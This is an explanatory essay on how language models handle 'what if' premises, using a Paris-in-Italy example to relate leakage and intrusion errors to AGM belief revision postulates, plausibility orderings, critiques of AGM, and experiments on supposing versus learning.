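# Supposed premises and stated beliefs in language models, measured against AGM belief revision

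## What it means for a model to suppose something

To suppose something is to accept it for the sake of argument, reason from it, and then drop it without changing one's beliefs. People do this when they weigh a plan, assume the opposite of what they want to prove, or work out what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Logicians study the practice with theories of belief change. The standard one is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Users ask language models to suppose something when they write "what if" or "imagine that", and AGM offers a standard to compare the answers against.

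In an example conversation, a user asks a model where Paris is, and the model answers France. The user writes, "Suppose Paris were in Italy," and asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in. The model answers Italy. The user asks about Lyon, and the model answers that Lyon would still be in France. Then the user writes, "Setting that aside, where is Paris?" and the model answers France again.

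All four answers are right. The model gives the first before the supposition, and it expresses one of the model's background beliefs, which are the beliefs it states when no supposition is in force. The model gives the next two during the supposition and the last after an exit cue, a phrase that ends a supposition, here "setting that aside".

A model that supposes Paris is in another country must also move the Eiffel Tower there and leave Lyon in France. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use the Eiffel Tower question to separate two abilities. The model needs contextual override to suppress the stored fact that Paris is in France, and selective retrieval to still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. They also test irrelevant premises, such as asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if New York were in Canada.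 Some questions have no forced answer under a premise. For example, logic alone does not settle what the capital of France would be if Paris were in another country.

After the supposition ends, the model should give its ordinary answers. A good result here means little without the answers given during the supposition, because a model that never applied the premise would also pass. If the premise moves Paris out of France, such a model would wrongly put the Eiffel Tower in France during the supposition and then correctly put Paris in France afterward. A model can also work out everything that follows from the premise and then keep applying it after the supposition ends.

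Philosophers of imagination make a similar distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) uses "mirroring" for the way an imagined situation follows the rules of the real one, and "quarantining" for the way its effects stay inside the episode. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children at a pretend tea party watched an adult tip over one of several empty cups. They then treated that cup as empty and the others as full. A child in such a game does not expect to find the table wet. Quarantining sometimes fails in people too, which the encyclopedia calls "contagion". For example, someone who imagines a tiger in the kitchen may hesitate to walk in.

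### Where the premise is kept

A person can presumably keep a supposition separate from their beliefs, but a language model has no separate place for one. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, distinguishes three forms of memory in language models: the parameters, which are the numbers set by training; the context window; and external stores that a model can search. An ordinary conversation does not change the parameters, so the premise goes into the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, defines this window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Messages and replies accumulate there, and earlier turns stay in full.

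By default, the programming interface to Claude keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again each time, according to Anthropic. Some newer features change who stores the text, but the model still works from text. In a trial feature, Anthropic's servers can hold the conversation so that the developer sends only the new messages. The coding tool Claude Code has a memory that lasts between sessions, which Anthropic describes as notes that the program loads into the context at the start. For very long conversations, the company recommends compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. This could turn a supposition into an assertion if the summary kept "Paris is in Italy" but lost the word "suppose".

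When the user asks for the last time where Paris is, the model computes its answer from a text that still contains the premise, the question about the Eiffel Tower and its own reply that the tower would stand in Italy. The exit cue adds three words to this text without removing any. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, describes the standard context window as "a passive, read-only buffer", in contrast to human working memory, which actively selects and maintains what a task needs. To answer correctly, the model must infer from the wording that the premise no longer applies.

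Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can carry something from turn to turn that nobody has written down. They told 17 models to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model had fixed on a number before it was asked, and answered honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" would add up to 1 across the ten questions. For eleven of the models the sum was below 0.05, because they said "no" to nearly everything. A few models came close to 1, but apparently by accident. One version of GPT-4o, for example, had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

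In a second game, the same researchers had GPT-4o silently choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight or hardness with that of other things. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of runs finished without a contradiction. The models in both tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may stay consistent for longer. If they do, it is probably because they read the transcript better, since Anthropic's current documentation still describes the same arrangement. Unlike a secret number, a supposition is written out by the user, so these results don't suggest that a model will lose the premise. They are evidence against the idea that it keeps a protected copy of its ordinary beliefs elsewhere while the premise is in force.

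Even without a separate store, a model can treat supposed and asserted sentences differently. While it processes the text, it may well compute that a sentence is hypothetical and use that in its answer. But it has to compute this again from the same text at every turn. The key-value cache, which holds intermediate results to save time, is also computed from that text and adds no information to it.

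This arrangement helps researchers because they can remove a premise completely, which they can't do with a person who has heard it. A developer can delete the supposition from the transcript and ask the last question again, and the model will answer as if nobody had mentioned Italy. Developers can also write the earlier turns themselves, including the model's turns, which Anthropic notes need not have come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore keep the rest of a conversation identical and vary only the exit cue, or only the premise.

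### Stated belief, leakage and intrusion

A stated belief is the answer a model gives when asked a question directly, or the probability it gives that answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this in measurable terms. Let x be the question, y the answer and c the text already in the context window. The stated belief is the distribution of answers p(y | x, ∅) when the context is empty, and p(y | x, c) after some context. A belief shift is the change from the first distribution to the second.

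Measuring a stated belief requires a distribution of answers, because a single answer can mislead. A model might place Paris in France 99 times out of 100 with an empty context, but only 90 times out of 100 after supposing that Paris is in Italy and then receiving an exit cue. Most users would see a correct answer and not notice that the stated belief had moved by nine percentage points.

Geng and colleagues asked models a set of questions, gave them a task, and asked the questions again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety queries, OpenAI's GPT-5 had shifted 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4, from the company xAI, shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political authors. None of this was supposition, because no one asked the models to accept anything for the sake of argument or ended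 the exercise with an exit cue. The researchers measured the shifts immediately and left open how long they last.

If debating or reading moves a model's answers, then a difference between the first and last answers in the Paris conversation need not come from the premise. The effect does not seem to depend on the most relevant sentences. When Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topics, Grok 4's shift after conservative texts stayed between 83% and 90%, compared with 90% for the full text. A careful experiment on supposition would therefore need to compare the final answer both with one given in an empty context and with one given after a conversation of the same length on the same subject in which nobody supposes anything.

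Stated belief is a measure of what a model says, which may differ from what it holds true, if it holds anything true at all. Geng and colleagues make the same reservation and note that people's stated beliefs can also differ from their real ones, for instance because they want to look good. They also measured behaviour by having the model choose an action that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. The two measures moved in the same direction but by different amounts. In the debates, GPT-5 shifted less in its actions (40.6%) than in its statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet shifted more in its actions (40.0%).

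The first of two kinds of error is leakage, the effect of a supposition on answers that should no longer depend on it. If the model in the example says after the exit cue that Paris is in Italy, or merely becomes less likely to say France because of the premise, the supposition has leaked. Some later answers should still depend on the premise. If the user asks what they had been supposing, "that Paris was in Italy" is the correct reply. The model may also go on saying that if Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be too, since that was true before the supposition. A supposition can also give someone a good reason to change their beliefs, as when a mathematician supposes a statement, derives a contradiction and then rejects the statement.

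Intrusion is the reverse error, in which real-world knowledge overrides the premise while the premise is in force, as when a model leaves the Eiffel Tower in France. Yamin and colleagues call this "context-ignoring", and *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) attributes the drop in models' performance on counterfactual premises mainly to the conflict between those premises and stored knowledge. But poor scores do not always mean intrusion. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 premises about cause and effect that contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the answers switched between the stored fact and the supposed one. They also describe "context-overfitting", in which a model follows the prompt too far. Moving Lyon to Italy along with Paris would be an example, and it is not leakage because it happens while the premise is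 in force.

### The second belief set

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, which is closed under logical consequence, so whatever follows from members of K is also in K. Revision takes K and a sentence φ and produces another belief set, K*φ, by accepting φ and restoring consistency. In the example, K contains "Paris is in France" and φ is "Paris is in Italy", so K*φ contains "Paris is in Italy" and whatever else the agent accepts under that premise.

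Revision in this sense is a function, so computing K*φ leaves K unchanged. An agent who learns that φ is true then replaces K with K*φ, while an agent who supposes φ consults K*φ but keeps K. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, call supposition "provisional belief revision" and define a theory of supposition as a function from the agent's actual state and a supposition to a hypothetical state. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, observes that an agent can give up a belief hypothetically "while he continues to fully believe what he fully believes".

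*Supposing and learning* (Bonanno, 2026) gives a formal model of the difference between the two. Each state of the agent, s, fixes both what the agent believes and what it believes on any given supposition. When the agent supposes φ, it consults its beliefs on that supposition but stays at s, so nothing has to be undone when the supposition ends. Bonanno quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote that when someone removes a belief in order to suppose its opposite, the removal "is not in earnest". Learning φ moves the agent to a new state, g(s, φ), which has its own beliefs and suppositional beliefs.

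Leakage therefore breaks no AGM postulate. The postulates are AGM's formal requirements on how K*φ must relate to K and to φ; one of them, for example, is that K*φ must contain φ. They do not specify whether the agent should answer the next question from K or K*φ. A model that puts Paris in Italy after the exit cue has answered from K*φ when it should have answered from K, though both sets may have nothing wrong with them. The model has broken the assumption that the change was provisional, which comes from what it means to suppose something and not from AGM.

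Intrusion, by contrast, can violate the postulates. If the model is asked to suppose that Paris is in Italy and denies it, then φ is missing from K*φ. If it accepts that Paris is in Italy and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but still puts the tower in France, its answers are inconsistent. AGM can therefore detect some errors during the supposition. Afterwards it can detect an error only if the answers also contradict one another, for example by putting Paris in France and the tower in both Paris and Italy, which would be incoherent even if no one had supposed anything.

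Treating the exit from a supposition as another AGM revision, this time of K*φ by "Paris is in France", does not guarantee a return to K. Suppose that in supposing Paris to be in Italy, the agent also gave up the belief that Paris is the capital of France. When the agent then accepts that Paris is in France, no postulate requires the lost belief to come back, because the postulates relate the new set only to K*φ, which does not contain it. Moreover, "setting that aside" withdraws the premise without asserting that Paris is in France or anything else, so there is nothing to revise by. To recover its ordinary answers, the agent has to go back to K, and a language model has to reconstruct K from its parameters while the text of the supposition is still in its context.

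A given case of leakage may be a mistake about Paris or a mistake about the conversation. "Setting that aside" can also mean that the speaker is changing the subject. If a model took the premise as information and the exit cue as a change of subject, answering "Italy" at the end would be consistent with AGM, and the mistake would be in how the model interpreted the user's words.

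## What AGM revision requires, and what it leaves open

AGM grew out of Alchourrón and Makinson's work on how legal codes change and Gärdenfors's work on how changes of belief relate to conditional sentences. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) combined the two into a general theory of how to remove a sentence from a body of beliefs and how to add one that contradicts those beliefs.

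*Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) reports that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson thought there was probably no single best way to revise beliefs, so they proposed postulates that any reasonable method should satisfy. AGM therefore rules out some combinations of answers that a language model might give under a supposition, but it leaves several answers open for most individual questions.

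### Expansion, contraction and revision

A belief set K is closed under logical consequence, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that Isaac Levi read K as what an agent is committed to believing, since nobody works out all the consequences of their beliefs. On this reading, a model that has put Paris in Italy and the Eiffel Tower in Paris is committed to putting the tower in Italy, even if nobody asks where the tower is.

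AGM builds revision from two simpler operations. Expansion adds a sentence φ and removes nothing, so K+φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}). Contraction, written K÷φ, adds nothing and removes enough that the remaining beliefs no longer imply φ. The Levi identity combines them:

K∗φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ

To suppose that Paris is in Italy, an agent first gives up the belief that Paris is not in Italy and then adds the premise. If it added the premise first, it would hold a contradiction. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so its belief set would contain every sentence in the language and would no longer show what the agent had believed before.

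The agent's only choice is what to give up in the contraction. K implies that Paris is not in Italy because it contains "Paris is in France" and "no city is in two countries", and the agent could give up either. Partial meet contraction, the 1985 paper's method for making this choice, starts from the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the sentences that all the picked remainders share.

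### The eight postulates

*Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) gives the standard list of eight AGM postulates. In the table, ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "contains nothing beyond".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure | K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
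| 2. Success | φ ∈ K∗φ | The agent accepts the premise. |
| 3. Inclusion | K∗φ ⊆ K+φ | The agent accepts only what follows from its old beliefs together with the premise. |
| 4. Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K+φ ⊆ K∗φ | If the premise does not contradict K, the agent gives up nothing. |
| 5. Consistency | K∗φ is inconsistent only if φ is a contradiction | A premise that could be true never leads to a contradiction. |
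| 6. Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K∗φ = K∗ψ | The wording of the premise makes no difference. |
| 7. Superexpansion | K∗(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K∗φ)+ψ | Supposing φ and ψ together gives only what follows from adding ψ to the result of supposing φ. |
| 8. Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then (K∗φ)+ψ ⊆ K∗(φ∧ψ) | If ψ is compatible with what the agent accepts under φ, supposing both gives everything that follows from adding ψ to that result. |

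*AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) traces the postulates to three principles, in order of priority: accept the new sentence, avoid contradictions, and otherwise preserve prior beliefs. It describes a fourth principle, that wording should not matter, as slightly more controversial.

Together, Inclusion and Vacuity require K∗φ to equal K+φ whenever the premise φ is compatible with K. If an agent with no opinion on whether it is raining in Paris supposes that it is, the agent keeps all its beliefs, adds the premise and draws the consequences.

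Postulates 7 and 8 link what an agent accepts under one premise to what it accepts under a stronger one. Together they require that K∗(φ∧ψ) = (K∗φ)+ψ whenever ψ is compatible with K∗φ. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that these postulates generalise Inclusion and Vacuity, which are the special case where φ is a tautology and so changes nothing.

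### Plausibility orderings and the Paris example

The postulates can also be stated in terms of possible worlds, which are easier to picture. A possible world is a consistent description that makes every sentence either true or false. A plausibility ordering ranks all the worlds, with ties allowed, and puts the worlds where everything in K is true at the top. K∗φ is the set of sentences that are true in all of the most plausible worlds where φ is true. Adam Grove introduced a version of this construction in 1988. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon later proved that, for languages with finitely many basic sentences, such orderings produce exactly the revision functions that satisfy the eight postulates. Choosing a method of revision therefore means choosing an ordering for each belief set.

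Take an agent with five beliefs:

1. Paris is in France.
2. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
3. The Eiffel Tower is in France.
4. Lyon is in France.
5. Whatever is in a city is in that city's country, and nothing is in two countries.

To keep the example small, let France and Italy be the only countries and let belief 5 hold in every world. The table gives two orderings, in which lower numbers mean more plausible worlds. The city ordering favours keeping the tower in its city, and the country ordering favours keeping it in its country.

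| Paris | Eiffel Tower | Lyon | City ordering | Country ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | in Paris, in France | France | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | in Paris, in Italy | France | 1 | 2 |
| Italy | outside Paris, in France | France | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | in Paris, in Italy | Italy | 3 | 3 |
| All other worlds | | | 4 | 4 |

Without a supposition, both orderings give the same beliefs, since only the world in the top row has rank 0. The premise "Paris is in Italy" rules out that world. With the city ordering, the most plausible remaining world is in the second row, so the agent keeps belief 2, gives up belief 3 and concludes that the tower is in Italy. With the country ordering, the agent keeps belief 3, gives up belief 2 and concludes that the tower is in France but outside Paris. The agent still believes that Lyon is in France under either ordering. Both results satisfy all eight postulates.

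A third agent might rank the two middle possibilities equally. It would then accept only what they have in common, which is that the tower is in Paris if and only if it is in Italy. If asked where the tower would be, it should answer that the premise does not settle the question.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder counted "Italy" as the right answer to the Eiffel Tower question, and most people would agree. But that judgement depends on something like the city ordering, which does not come from AGM. It may also depend on how a reader imagines Paris coming to be in Italy. If the border had run elsewhere, the tower would be in the same spot and in Italy, but if people had built Paris at a site in what is now Italy, they might still have built the tower in France.

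Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws explain more than single facts, so an agent should usually keep the laws. In the Paris example, this protects belief 5 but does not help the agent choose between beliefs 2 and 3, which are both single facts. Entrenchment is also another way to formulate AGM revision. An agent accepts ψ under the premise φ exactly when "if φ, then ψ" is more entrenched than "not φ". Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM needs such a preference structure but offers little guidance on where to get one.

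### When the premise contradicts K

Most counterfactual questions ask for a revision by something the agent believes to be false. The inclusion and vacuity postulates do not constrain such revisions. If φ is "Paris is in Italy" and K contains "Paris is not in Italy", then K+φ contains a contradiction and therefore every sentence in the language. Inclusion requires only that K∗φ be a subset of K+φ, which is then true of any set of sentences. Vacuity applies only to premises that K does not contradict.

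Of the six basic postulates, this leaves Closure, Success, Consistency and Extensionality, and none of them mentions the agent's old beliefs. An agent could satisfy all eight postulates by dropping everything it believed except what follows from the premise. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, calls this the trivial update:

- K∗φ = K+φ if φ is consistent with K
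- K∗φ = Cn(φ) otherwise

An agent that revised in this way and supposed that Paris is in Italy would have no opinion on where Lyon is, or on whether water boils. Postulates 7 and 8 allow this because, once φ contradicts K, adding ψ to Cn(φ) gives Cn(φ∧ψ), the same result as supposing φ and ψ together. In terms of worlds, the trivial update comes from an ordering that puts the worlds of K at the top and ranks all others equally. A language model that answered every counterfactual question with "in that scenario, anything could be different" would come close to revising this way.

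The construction is also called full meet revision, because the agent keeps only what all the remainders share. The belief that Lyon is in France drops out, even though it is consistent with Paris being in Italy, because K is logically closed. Since K contains "Paris is not in Italy", it also contains the weaker sentence "if Lyon is in France, then Paris is not in Italy". That sentence and "Lyon is in France" together imply that Paris is not in Italy, so no remainder can contain both. Some remainders keep the belief about Lyon and others keep the artificial conditional, so full meet revision discards both.

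One way around this is to revise a belief base, a smaller set that holds only the beliefs an agent has in their own right. The conditional about Lyon would not be in the base, so it could not compete with the belief about Lyon. The result depends on which beliefs the base contains. An agent who only infers the tower's country from its being in Paris will conclude that the tower is in Italy. If "the Eiffel Tower is in France" is also in the base, the agent has to choose what to give up, as in the two orderings above. That sentence probably appears many times in a language model's training data, which may make the real location harder to override.

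AGM also allows a revision to reverse an unrelated belief, which is stranger than forgetting it. Aravanis and colleagues give the example of an agent who believes two unrelated sentences, a and b, and who comes to believe "not b" as well after revising by "not a". Similarly, if an ordering ranked a world with both Paris and Lyon in Italy just below the actual one, an agent who supposed that Paris is in Italy would conclude that Lyon is too.

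Authors often present minimal change as the idea behind AGM, but when a premise contradicts K, minimal change has to come from the ordering. Rott goes further in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* and argues that it is a dogma to see minimal change as the foundation of belief revision theories. Freund and Lehmann show why keeping as much as possible can be the wrong aim. Suppose an agent expects rain in both Paris and Orléans and then learns that the sky over Paris is cloudless. It could go on expecting rain in Orléans, but if it also believes that Orléans is normally dry when Paris has no clouds, it is more reasonable to conclude that it will rain in neither. They therefore describe an agent that forgets K altogether when φ contradicts it and adopts φ with everything that normally goes with it, and this agent also satisfies all eight postulates.

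### Protecting unrelated beliefs

Parikh proposed an extra condition to rule out the trivial update. He writes that he has beliefs about where his children are, about the health of his teeth and about a coming election in India. If he turns out to be wrong about the children, his beliefs about the election should stay as they are. His axiom P applies when K splits into two parts, A and B, that share no vocabulary. If the premise uses only the vocabulary of A, the agent should revise A and leave B alone:

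If K = Cn(A, B), then K∗φ = (Cn(A) ∗′ φ) + B

Here ∗′ is a revision within the vocabulary of A. In the Paris example, the beliefs about Paris and the tower make up one part and the belief that Lyon is in France makes up the other, so the revision has to keep the belief about Lyon. The axiom does not favour the city ordering or the country ordering, because the choice between them concerns only beliefs in the first part.

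Parikh proved his axiom consistent with the six basic postulates, and Pavlos Peppas and colleagues later extended the result to all eight. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (2007), by Kourousias and AGM co-founder Makinson, confirms that AGM revision can violate Parikh's condition and shows how to modify AGM revision to satisfy it.

Aravanis and colleagues describe the axiom as a first step that covers only a special case. One difficulty is that it derives relevance from the agent's beliefs. The example above avoided a problem by letting belief 5 hold in every world. If the rule that a building is in the same country as its city is instead an ordinary belief, the separate facts about Paris and the tower already imply this instance of it. K then splits into those separate facts, and axiom P requires the agent to keep believing that the tower is in Paris and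 in France after accepting that Paris is in Italy, so the agent would have to give up the rule. To get the expected answer, someone has to specify that a building's country depends on its city's, because neither the eight postulates nor axiom P does so.

### What a test can detect

A single answer to a counterfactual question seldom violates AGM. If a model supposes that Paris is in Italy and says that the Eiffel Tower is in France, it may have failed to apply the premise or given up the belief that the tower is in Paris. Even the answer "Lyon would be in Italy" violates no AGM postulate, though it violates axiom P. The clear exception is an answer that denies the premise itself, which violates Success. Testing for other violations requires comparing several answers.

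The simplest check is for consistency. An experimenter can ask, under the same supposition, which country Paris is in, which city the tower is in and which country the tower is in. "Italy, Paris, Italy" fits the city ordering, and "Italy, Lyon, France" is also compatible with AGM, but "Italy, Paris, France" contradicts belief 5. That last combination is consistent if the model gives up belief 5, so the experimenter should also ask whether the model still holds it. Each question is best asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because otherwise the model can read its earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

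Testing extensionality requires two premises that are logically equivalent but worded differently. A demanding pair would be "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is in Italy, and at least one of Paris and Lyon is in Italy". The second half of the longer premise follows from the first, so a model that leaves Lyon in France under the short version should also leave it there under the long one. A failure would need careful interpretation, because people rarely mention a city for no reason, and a model might take the mention of Lyon as a hint that the user wants Lyon to be in Italy too.

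Postulates 7 and 8 allow tests with combined premises. The easiest test adds a claim that the model already accepts under the original premise. If a model answers that Lyon would still be in France if Paris were in Italy, then its other answers should be the same under "suppose Paris were in Italy" and "suppose Paris were in Italy and Lyon were still in France". A model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Italy under the first premise and in France under the second would violate the postulates, although either answer alone would be acceptable.

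Premises with "or" provide another test. Hans Rott showed that, given the six basic postulates, postulates 7 and 8 hold exactly when K∗(φ∨ψ) equals K∗φ, K∗ψ or their intersection. Suppose a model says the tower would be in Italy if Paris were in Italy, and in Spain if Paris were in Spain. When it is asked to suppose that Paris is in one or the other, the postulates allow it to answer "Italy", "Spain" or "one of the two", but not "France".

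A failure on postulate 7 or 8 is weaker evidence of irrationality than a contradiction. Parikh leaves both out because he sees no strong intuitive reason for them, and Freund and Lehmann report that some authors reject postulate 8. It would also be unfair to expect perfect results from a model with thousands of interacting beliefs because, as Almeida and Casals note, AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A test with five beliefs is small enough to avoid that difficulty.

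Randomness complicates all these tests. AGM allows only belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, whereas a model's stated belief is a distribution over answers. If a model outputs "Italy" in half of its runs and "France" in the other half, it will appear to violate Extensionality whenever single runs with two equivalent wordings happen to differ. Researchers therefore need to compare the distributions under the two wordings, with enough runs to tell a real difference from chance.

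### Friedman and Halpern's critique

Friedman and Halpern (2018), in *Belief Revision*, a critique whose first version appeared in 1996, argue that an agent's beliefs K and the new sentence φ do not together determine the result of revision, although the notation K∗φ implies that they do. Two agents with the same K may both believe p and q and then learn that p and q are not both true. Each will give up whichever it is less sure of, so one may give up p and the other q.

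The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

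The city and country orderings differ in the same way. Two agents, one with each ordering, would give the same answers to every ordinary question and disagree only under a supposition. So a complete record of a model's background beliefs would not be enough to predict its counterfactual answers. Two models with the same score on factual questions could give different answers about the tower without either making a mistake.

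Defenders of AGM reply that the extra information belongs in the revision function, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set but different selection functions. Friedman and Halpern accept this for a single revision, but object that an agent's priorities may change once it has learned something, so the same function may not be right for the next revision. This is the problem of iterated revision. To address it, Friedman and Halpern apply the postulates to an epistemic state, E, that includes the ordering as well as the beliefs. Success then becomes φ ∈ Bel(E∗φ), where Bel(E) is the set of beliefs in E, and the other postulates change in the same way. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, suggests representing a belief state by a function that takes whole sequences of inputs. The difficulty is smaller for supposition than for learning, because an agent who drops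 the premise returns to its old ordering.

Friedman and Halpern's other main objection concerns Success, which requires the agent to believe whatever sentence it revises by. In 1989 Rott listed Success among the postulates "beyond controversy", but the Stanford Encyclopedia now calls it the most controversial of the six basic postulates. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. This one observation will probably not change her mind, and they think it should not have to. They ask theorists to specify, before judging the postulates, whether an agent knows its observations are true or only believes them.

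One common reply, from Gärdenfors, is that revision happens after an agent has accepted a sentence, so AGM does not yet apply to the scientist. Friedman and Halpern find this reasonable but note that it leaves the hard part, deciding what to accept, outside the theory. The other common reply is to add that decision to the theory. In credibility-limited revision, the agent first checks whether the sentence is credible, then revises by it if so and keeps K if not. Logicians are still developing this approach, for example in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026).

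Most of this objection does not apply to supposition. Someone who supposes that Paris is in Italy accepts the premise because the exercise requires it, whether or not it is credible. A model that refused to reason from the premise because it was not credible would fail to do what was asked. Friedman and Halpern's preferred scenario, in which agents know their observations to be true, fits supposition badly for the same reason. It leaves K∗φ undefined when φ conflicts with something the agent knows, as counterfactual premises usually do. Success causes trouble for supposition only when the premise is a contradiction, because K∗φ then contains every sentence. AGM does not represent how a person who assumes something impossible in order to refute it draws only a few chosen consequences and stops at the absurd one.

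Camargo defends AGM more generally by arguing that it describes rational revision, so real cases that violate the postulates are irrational. This answers critics who point out that people do not revise their beliefs as AGM requires, but not Friedman and Halpern, who question whether the postulates are the right norms until someone has described the situation they are meant for. The same question arises when a language model fails one of the tests above. If the model moves Lyon because it treated a redundant mention of the city as a hint, it has violated Extensionality but may have interpreted the user correctly.

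## Supposing, learning, and the two kinds of "if"

Violating AGM is evidence against a model's answer to a hypothetical question only if AGM is the right theory of such questions, and logicians disagree about whether it is. Most read K∗φ as what an agent should believe after learning φ, while a minority read it as what the agent should accept while supposing φ. Questions that begin "suppose Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy" and "suppose Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy" also seem to have different answers, although their premises describe the same event.

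### The case for AGM as a theory of supposing

Isaac Levi thought that AGM gave a poor account of rational belief change and a better one of "reasoning for the sake of the argument". In the preface to *For the Sake of the Argument*, Levi (1996) recalls that John Collins, who ran a reading group with him at Columbia University, held the opposite view, that AGM suits belief change and supposition needs imaging, a rule that moves probability from one possible world to another.

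Bonanno, in *Supposing versus learning*, supports Levi by translating the AGM postulates into statements about conditionals. On his reading, ψ belongs to K∗φ when the agent believes the conditional "if φ, then ψ", whether the conditional uses "is" or "were". Success then requires only that the agent believe "if φ, then φ", so critics who say that Success puts too much trust in new information are objecting to a trivial requirement. Vacuity is still a substantive requirement. If the agent considers φ possible and believes that φ is false or ψ is true, it must also believe that if φ were the case, ψ would be.

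The main example comes from Stalnaker's *Belief revision in games* (1998). Someone believes that General Smith is a better judge of character than they are, that he sends only brave men into battle, and that Private Jones is a coward. They conclude that Smith will not send Jones. If they suppose that Smith does send him, they expect Jones, as a coward, to run away. But if they learn that Smith has sent him, they trust the general's judgement, conclude that Jones is brave, and expect him to stay.

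Bonanno explains the difference between supposing and learning with Levi's remark that a supposition needs no justification. Someone who supposes that General Smith sends Jones into battle can still believe that Jones is a coward, because they don't have to explain why Smith sent him. Smith could have made a mistake or run out of brave soldiers. Someone who learns that Smith sent Jones has to work out why they were wrong.

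Stalnaker interprets his own example differently. He reads "if Jones were sent into battle, he would run away" as a causal claim about how Jones is disposed to behave, and "if Jones is sent into battle, he won't run away" as a description of how the speaker would change their mind. On this view, the contrast is between two kinds of "if", and a person can suppose in either way without learning anything.

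Bonanno has another example that doesn't depend on this choice. His friend Bob has complained for years about his long commute and has made an offer on one of three houses. Bonanno believes that Bob chose house A, the closest to work. If Bonanno supposes that Bob didn't choose A, he could keep his theory about the commute and conclude that Bob chose B, the next closest. If he learns that Bob didn't choose A, he could decide that Bob cares more about size and conclude that Bob chose C, the largest. Bonanno says only that these responses are defensible, and someone who supposed that Bob didn't choose A might also doubt the theory about the commute.

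AGM permits every answer in these examples. The premise that Smith sends Jones into battle contradicts K, so the result depends on the plausibility ordering. An ordering can rank the worlds where Smith sends a coward above those where Jones is brave, or the reverse. The examples therefore show that an agent may need one ordering for supposing and another for learning, which is compatible with using AGM for both.

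### How people suppose and learn

According to probability theory, a person who learns B and nothing else should assign A the same probability they gave it when they only supposed B. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) ran three experiments with Princeton undergraduates to test whether people do this.

The first two experiments, with 40 students each, used decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. Students watched the whole deck go by too fast to count and then drew a card face down. In the learning group, the experimenter uncovered half the card, for example the dog, and asked how likely the other half was to be green. In the supposing group, the card stayed face down and the experimenter asked how likely green was, supposing that the card showed a dog. Learners' estimates were closer to the true proportions, with an average error of 0.09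 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for supposers.

The average estimates of the two groups were almost equal in both experiments, at about 0.5. This is weak evidence that learning and supposing had the same effect, because the researchers chose at random whether to ask about green or yellow, or about dog or duck, which pulls both averages towards 0.5 even if the effects differ.

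In the third experiment, 60 students estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Learners first saw the real result for one state on a website and then gave the probability of the same result in another. Supposers answered the same questions while supposing the first result, and a control group heard nothing about a first state. Supposing the first result barely affected the average estimate, which was 0.53 for supposers and 0.51 for the control group, while learning it had a considerable effect, with an average of 0.64.

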